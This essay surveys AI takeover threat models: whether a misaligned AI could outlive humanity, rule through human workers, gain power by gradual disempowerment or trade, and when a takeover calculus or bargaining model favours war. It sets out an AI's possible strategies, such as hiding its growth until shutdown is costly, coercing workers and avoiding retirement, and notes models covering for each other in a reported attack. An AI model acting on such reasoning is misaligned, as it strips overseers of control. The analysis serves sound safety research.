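Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI system might be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that a system that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably destroy itself too, because it would lose the people who run the power grid and make the chips, along with the engineers' unwritten knowledge.

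AI Impacts argues that a clever system would have to try all these jobs before it could be confident of doing them itself, and that learning the skills takes practice even with perfect robot hands. Tests would also be conspicuous. A developer should find it much easier to notice a system making semiconductors than to tell whether it is lying about its aims. The system could instead try to persuade or enslave people with the right skills, but it would need nearly all of them, and they live all over the world.

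The argument assumes that the system has long-term goals and must survive to achieve them. AI Impacts accepts that a system without such goals might destroy both humanity and itself, just as some murderers also kill themselves.

The AI Impacts argument also assumes that the system can wait, although its developer might retire it before it could test a supply chain. If the system gave an untested supply chain a 20 per cent chance of working, but thought it had only a 10 per cent chance of staying undiscovered long enough to test one properly, killing everyone early would look better to it. AI Impacts shows that this would be a terrible gamble for such a system, but doesn't rule out that some system would take it.

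A reader commented that the essay overstates the difficulties because it never treats them as a problem the AI system would be trying to solve. A participant in an online discussion of work by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried that approach with a scenario in which everyone dies, leaving one AI system of human ability running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and abandoned data centres, and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can work for 30 years. Chips might last for decades if the system kept them cool and free of dust. With no customers to satisfy, it could eventually make chips by a slower method that needs simpler machines than today's factories use.

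Another participant objected that power stations would fail within days or weeks, which would stop everything else. This objection doesn't apply to a system with its own solar panels, and the objector conceded that such a system could rebuild, slowly and painfully.

How quickly robots could multiply depends on how fast they build new robots and how fast they break. If their number doubled every six months, two robots would become a million in nine and a half years. If it doubled every two years, this would take 38 years, by which time the original solar panels would be past their expected life. If robots typically broke beyond repair before building a replacement, their number would shrink to zero.

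The scenario also depends on three conditions that favour the AI. Human-level AI must fit on one chip, whereas developers run their largest models on groups of chips with fast connections between them. Robots must be good enough to build other robots from salvage, which nobody has demonstrated. And every human must already be dead, because a few survivors with simple tools could stop the work. So the salvage argument shows that a very capable system might survive without today's supply chain, but a system still relying on its developer's servers would have to kill everyone first.

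### A limited number of directed workers

An AI system could become much more independent of humans while still relying on them for physical work. Cotra asked Lee about a population of AI systems that relied on people doing unskilled physical work. The
workers would wear cameras on their heads and take instructions from the AI through earpieces. They would not need to understand chips, because the AI would supply the knowledge.

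Lee thought that could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, rather than the thousand Cotra had mentioned. Cotra replied that she meant thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee still disagreed, because the jobs that robots can't finish are spread across the world. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a floor to join a cable, or be at the right mine in Chile when a machine jams.

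AI systems could need many human workers simply because the sites they rely on are spread out. If they relied on 20,000 mines, factories, ports and power stations, and each needed one person on hand at all hours, covering the shifts would take about five people per site, or 100,000 in total, even if robots did almost everything else. Those workers would also need food, housing and medical care, which would take more workers or more robots.

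A smaller AI population could manage with fewer sites, so the number of people needed isn't fixed. Lee was unsure whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. They therefore disagree about how far that number will fall, and how soon.

Cotra wants somebody to map the whole production chain and track how many people it needs over time. The number matters because an AI system that needed a few thousand people might recruit them through bribery, threats or sympathy. Ten million willing helpers would amount to a political movement, which would be hard to keep secret.

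### Control without extinction

An AI system that killed everyone would have to be completely self-sufficient to survive. Lasting control requires less self-sufficiency, and Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Similarly, the Spaniards who conquered Mexico did not have to farm it themselves, because they could collect the tribute that its people already paid.

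Most people who run power stations and water systems would have reason to keep working after a takeover, because their own families need electricity and water. An AI system that ruled them would not have to persuade each one to serve it. But it would have to stop them from cutting off its data centres, which they could do without blacking out a city. So it would need reliable control of those sites, or enough power over people elsewhere to deter them.

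Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with taking orders through an earpiece. Specialists such as chip engineers would be in the best position to refuse, since the system could threaten them but could not easily replace them. Their leverage would shrink as AI systems learned to do their work. Meanwhile, a ruling system could have people build the robots and factories it lacked, much as the AI in the *AI 2027* scenario does before it turns on them.

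## Does economic integration remove the need for an independent base?

An AI system that never broke with people would not need hardware and power out of their reach. This could happen if people slowly lost control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling, or if AI systems with their own aims found that work and trade served those aims better than war. Both cases involve economic integration, in which AI systems do much of the economy's ordinary work and perhaps own property. But integration might keep the peace only while AI systems are weak.

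### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why governments and companies serve people. The first is that people deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that the institutions need people. The paper considers the second reason more important, though harder to notice because nobody has seen institutions that can do without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore mostly employ people to make things for other people.

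AI could weaken several of these needs at once.

| What institutions need from people | How this protects people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Wages give people money, so companies make what they want | Companies use AI labour, and less money reaches workers |
| Taxes | Governments gain from an educated, productive population | Governments live off AI companies' profits |
| Consent and obedience | Citizens can rebel, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders | Automated forces carry out orders and suppress protest |
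| An audience for ideas | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them | AI systems create and spread ideas themselves |

This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its user asks. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

Attempts to fix one institution can also put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would not starve when wages disappeared. But they would rely for that income on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

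Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first be richer than they are now, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

An AI system would not need a hidden base during such a decline, because people would have no obvious moment at which to cut it off. However, the decline would count as a takeover only if it were irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as a loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way of restoring it. If voters could still order the machines shut down and have the order carried out, they would not have permanently lost control.

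Open conflict might therefore come late, when people tried to take back their influence. Something would have to make them fail, such as automated police, their inability to live without the machines, or an independent base. Gradual disempowerment removes the need for a base only if people never seriously try to regain influence, or if the economy has become too hard to switch off by the time they do.

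### Who would lose power?

If wages fell to zero, the 60 per cent of income that now pays for labour would go to whoever owned the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, points out that these owners would still be human by default. Even if AI systems earned wages, they might not get rich, because anyone could start more copies and competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent.

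On this view, most people might lose power, but a small group of owners and officials would gain it. The notes' author doubts that this group would compete so hard that they all lost control, especially if honest AI advisers warned them. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

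But legal ownership can outlast control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares human owners in a competitive AI economy to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Beren doubts that the human owners would keep their position, even if they started out owning all the capital and the transition were peaceful.

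The royal example can also support the opposite conclusion, since Britain's kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution. If AI systems displaced human owners in a similar way, they would openly break with those owners several times.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) raises a different objection, that Chinese and American AI systems are unlikely to collude against humans. The post argues that everyone else could already gang up on any one person and take what he has, but this hardly ever happens. It expects "checks and balances forever". This is a good argument against a coordinated takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on coordination. In their account, competition causes the harm, and more rivals could mean more competition.

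In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the risk worse, and that society slides into catastrophe in them without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest but expect governments with AI to get better at preventing it. Jedlička also argues that people act on what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour makes them empty a sound bank, so fear of AI could cause serious conflict before AI itself did. These are good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, and people might start switching machines off during such conflicts.

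Later work has extended the hypothesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that one AI system could produce the same outcome without competition. If its only goal were human welfare, it might still weaken people's ability to overrule it, because the loss would do little harm as measured by that goal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that the process could begin before AI replaces anyone. Teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

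Oil states offer some evidence. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with large oil revenues rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent a lot on their citizens while giving them little political power. Oil states are therefore better evidence that people might lose political influence than that they would lose their livelihoods.

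### Barnett's case for trade

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI models, thinks AI systems could have very different goals from humans and still have no good reason to fight them. If the law let them own property, they could sell their work and spend the money on those goals. A takeover could fail, and planning one would be dangerous because each additional ally might expose the plot. War would also destroy things that both sides could have used.

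Barnett adds that AI systems would value predictable laws. Each generation of AI would expect a better one to replace it, so it would have a reason not to set a precedent for robbing the old and obsolete. People already live among others who don't share their values, and most don't try to seize power. He accepts that the argument fails for a system that wants to steal for its own sake.

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* applies the same reasoning to an AI system that cares only about making paperclips. The system might like to turn the whole world into paperclips, but if it could not win a revolution alone, it might get more paperclips by working, investing and buying them. Assadi also works at Mechanize, as chief of staff, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Mechanize sells its products to leading AI developers, so it gains from rapid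 AI development, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* claims that legal freedom would give AI systems less reason to deceive people, and that AI systems that shared human aims could donate their earnings. Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend AI rights on similar grounds.

Barnett's peaceful future could look a lot like gradual disempowerment. He accepts that AI systems might lawfully acquire almost all the world's wealth, and thinks this would be much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself. A comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares AI agents to human children, who also inherit control of the future from the people before them. People who want humans to remain in charge will object to this outcome, though those who accept the comparison may not.

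### Taking what one could buy

Critics object that Europeans often took land they could have bought. If land costs 100 to buy and 30 to seize, someone who cares only about cost will seize it, however much both sides might have gained from trade in the past. The East India Company had traded in India for a century and a half before it conquered Bengal and began paying for Indian goods with Bengal's own taxes.

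Barnett's point about the rule of law is a partial answer, since robbery makes everyone's property less safe. But a group can respect property among its own members while robbing outsiders. For example, Spanish property law worked well for Cortés's creditors while he conquered Mexico. AI systems might similarly honour contracts with each other but not with people.

Assadi recognises a version of this problem. His argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching to a different rule about whose property counts. That seems likely if humans and AI systems own shares in the same companies, use the same courts and trade with each other every day, but less likely once AI systems trade mostly among themselves.

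### When people have little left to sell

Trade gives an AI system a reason to keep people around only if they have something it wants. At present, people and machines mostly depend on each other. A barber's chair and scissors, for example, are useless without a barber. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expects that with sufficiently advanced AI, machines will replace labour instead of making it more valuable.

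If AI were better at every job, people might earn too little to live on, even if they could always find something to sell, as an economist might reply. Suppose a person writes one report a day, and an AI system that costs $1 a day to run writes ten of the same quality. A customer would still pay the person, but no more than ten cents a report, so the person would earn at most ten cents a day.

People would then have to live off property or government payments. An AI system that wanted a power station might have a reason to hire the station's owner for ten cents a day, but that would not give it a reason to respect her ownership. She would have to rely on the courts and police to protect her property, and therefore on whoever controlled them.

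### Comparing a takeover with the best peaceful alternative

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to work out when a rational AI system would choose peace over attempting a takeover. Many arguments about AI risk assume that a system could take over easily and by many routes. Carlsmith thinks the choice becomes much more complicated without that assumption. The system has to weigh its chance of success, how much it would gain, how bad failure would be, and how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, and compare all this with its best alternative to a takeover.

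With P as the chance of success, it attempts a takeover only if

P × value of success + (1 − P) × value of failure − objection to the methods > value of the best peaceful alternative

Suppose, as in the example of AI rights, that a system values success at 100, peace at 40 and failure at 0. It attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If failure would be a disaster valued at −50, the chance must be above 60 per cent. If the system also objects to the lying or killing involved, and this lowers the value of any attempt by 15, the chance must be above 70 per cent.

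This supports Barnett as long as takeovers are hard. If the same system became powerful enough to have a 95 per cent chance of success, an attempt would be worth 77.5 to it, and a peaceful life worth 40 would no longer be enough. As it grew stronger, people would have to offer it more or make sure that it objected much more to the methods used in a takeover.

Carlsmith also requires that the system care about a future distant enough for a takeover to be useful. A takeover wouldn't help a system that only wants to fetch coffee in the next five minutes. He notes that a takeover might begin with a system seeking only a little more freedom or money, or a better chance of surviving.

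### Peace as a bargain

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein agrees with Barnett that war is wasteful but reaches a gloomier conclusion. He acknowledges that the paper grew partly out of an online exchange between Barnett and the writer Wei Dai. It uses a standard political science model in which two sides either divide a pot of resources by agreement or fight over it.

Suppose the pot is worth 100, war would destroy a fifth of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 0.5 × 80, or 40, from fighting, so any deal that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both than war. More generally, if the AI side wins with probability p and war destroys a share d, both sides prefer to war any deal that gives the AI side between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) of the pot.

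They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 56 from a war, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI because the two sides have never fought, test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and many people may assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools.

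Even if both sides agree about the odds of winning a war, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. This problem gets worse if AI systems are growing stronger. Suppose, for example, that the economy produces 100 units in each of the next two decades, and that AI systems control 10 per cent of it in the first and 80 per cent in the second. Each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the economy at the time. A war now would destroy a fifth of output in both decades, and the winner would keep the rest.

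If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 160, or 144, and the AI systems can expect 16. Both would do better under a deal that gave humans all 100 in the first decade and 50 in the second, for a total of 150, and left the AI systems with 50.

But by the second decade the AI systems could expect 0.8 × 80, or 64, from a war, so they would have no reason to settle for the 50 they had agreed to. Humans could then count on no more than 36, for a total of 136, which is less than the 144 they can expect from fighting at once. So humans fight, even though both sides would have preferred the original deal.

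| AI share in the second decade | Least the AI systems would accept then | Most humans could get from peace over both decades | Do humans fight now for 144? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 176 | No |
| 50% | 40 | 160 | No |
| 70% | 56 | 144 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 64 | 136 | Yes |
| 90% | 72 | 128 | Yes |

The example depends heavily on how destructive war is. If fighting destroyed half of all output, humans could expect only 90 from war, less than they would get in the first decade of peace alone.

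For a developer today, breaking with a misaligned AI system could be as simple as withdrawing one model. A system that expected to become stronger would therefore want people not to notice its growth, or not to care about it, until shutting it down had become expensive. Economic integration could help with both, because the system's growing share of the economy would look like ordinary business success. The system would still need a way to survive if people broke with it early, so integration would postpone its need for an independent base but not remove it.

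Goldstein's analysis covers only AI systems with roughly human-level power. He argues that much weaker systems would pose little risk and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The analysis therefore starts at a level of power that no AI system is known to have reached, and doesn't cover how a system would reach it while people could still turn it off.

### Concessions that shift power

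Some deals are hard to make because whoever gets the disputed thing gains an advantage in later disputes. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground brought a military advantage. He sees the same problem with AI, since a system would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger if humans let it improve itself.

People could offer an AI system an independent base, with its own data centre and power supply, in return for a promise of peace. But the system would then have less to fear from breaking that promise.

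Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica. Wars between humans often stay limited because both sides have borders, cities and civilians, and each can spare the other's if the other does the same. AI systems may have none of these, and their data centres may be inside human cities. A territory of their own would create a border that both sides could recognise, but it would also give AI systems a place to fight from. Whether this is wise depends on how much a clear border reduces the chance of war, and there is no comparable case to learn from.

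His other proposals include better tests of what AI systems can do, more trade with them, and limits on how fast they improve. In the two-decade example, keeping the AI share below 70 per cent would preserve the peace.

### What would settle these disagreements?

Gradual disempowerment and trade differ in whether people keep their property and political power. Share registers are weak evidence of this, because an owner may have no real control. Better evidence would be what happens when owners order a profitable AI-run company to do something that loses it money, or when voters demand a heavy tax on AI income. If people usually got their way as AI's share of the economy grew, the critics of gradual disempowerment would look right. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. A steep rise in both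 would be worrying, especially if people rarely managed to reverse the AI systems' decisions.

Barnett's and Assadi's arguments are strongest if there are many AI systems and none can win alone. The attack on Hugging Face is a bad sign, because copies of two OpenAI models worked together on it, and none of the agents METR studied told a person. But both models came from one company, so the attack is little evidence about whether American and Chinese systems would cooperate. Researchers could test this by rewarding models from rival developers for exposing each other's misconduct. If the models still covered for each other, people should not count on competition to keep them safe. Goldstein recommends building AI systems in very different ways, partly to make it harder for them to cooperate.

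A break between AI systems and people would harm both, because each depends on the other. Cotra and Lee guess that AI systems still need tens of millions of people. People are also becoming dependent on AI. A hospital or tax office could measure its own dependence by switching off its AI systems for a day and recording what stopped working.

One-sided dependence might also preserve peace, but on much worse terms for humans. Suppose AI systems have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. The war would destroy 10 per cent of the pot if they won, but 80 per cent if humans won, because people could no longer run the economy themselves. Humans could then expect only 4 out of 100 from fighting (a 20 per cent chance of keeping 20), so they might accept a deal that left them with 5. If AI systems needed fewer human workers each year while hospitals and tax offices did worse in each shutdown test,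 people would be losing bargaining power even though nobody had broken an agreement.
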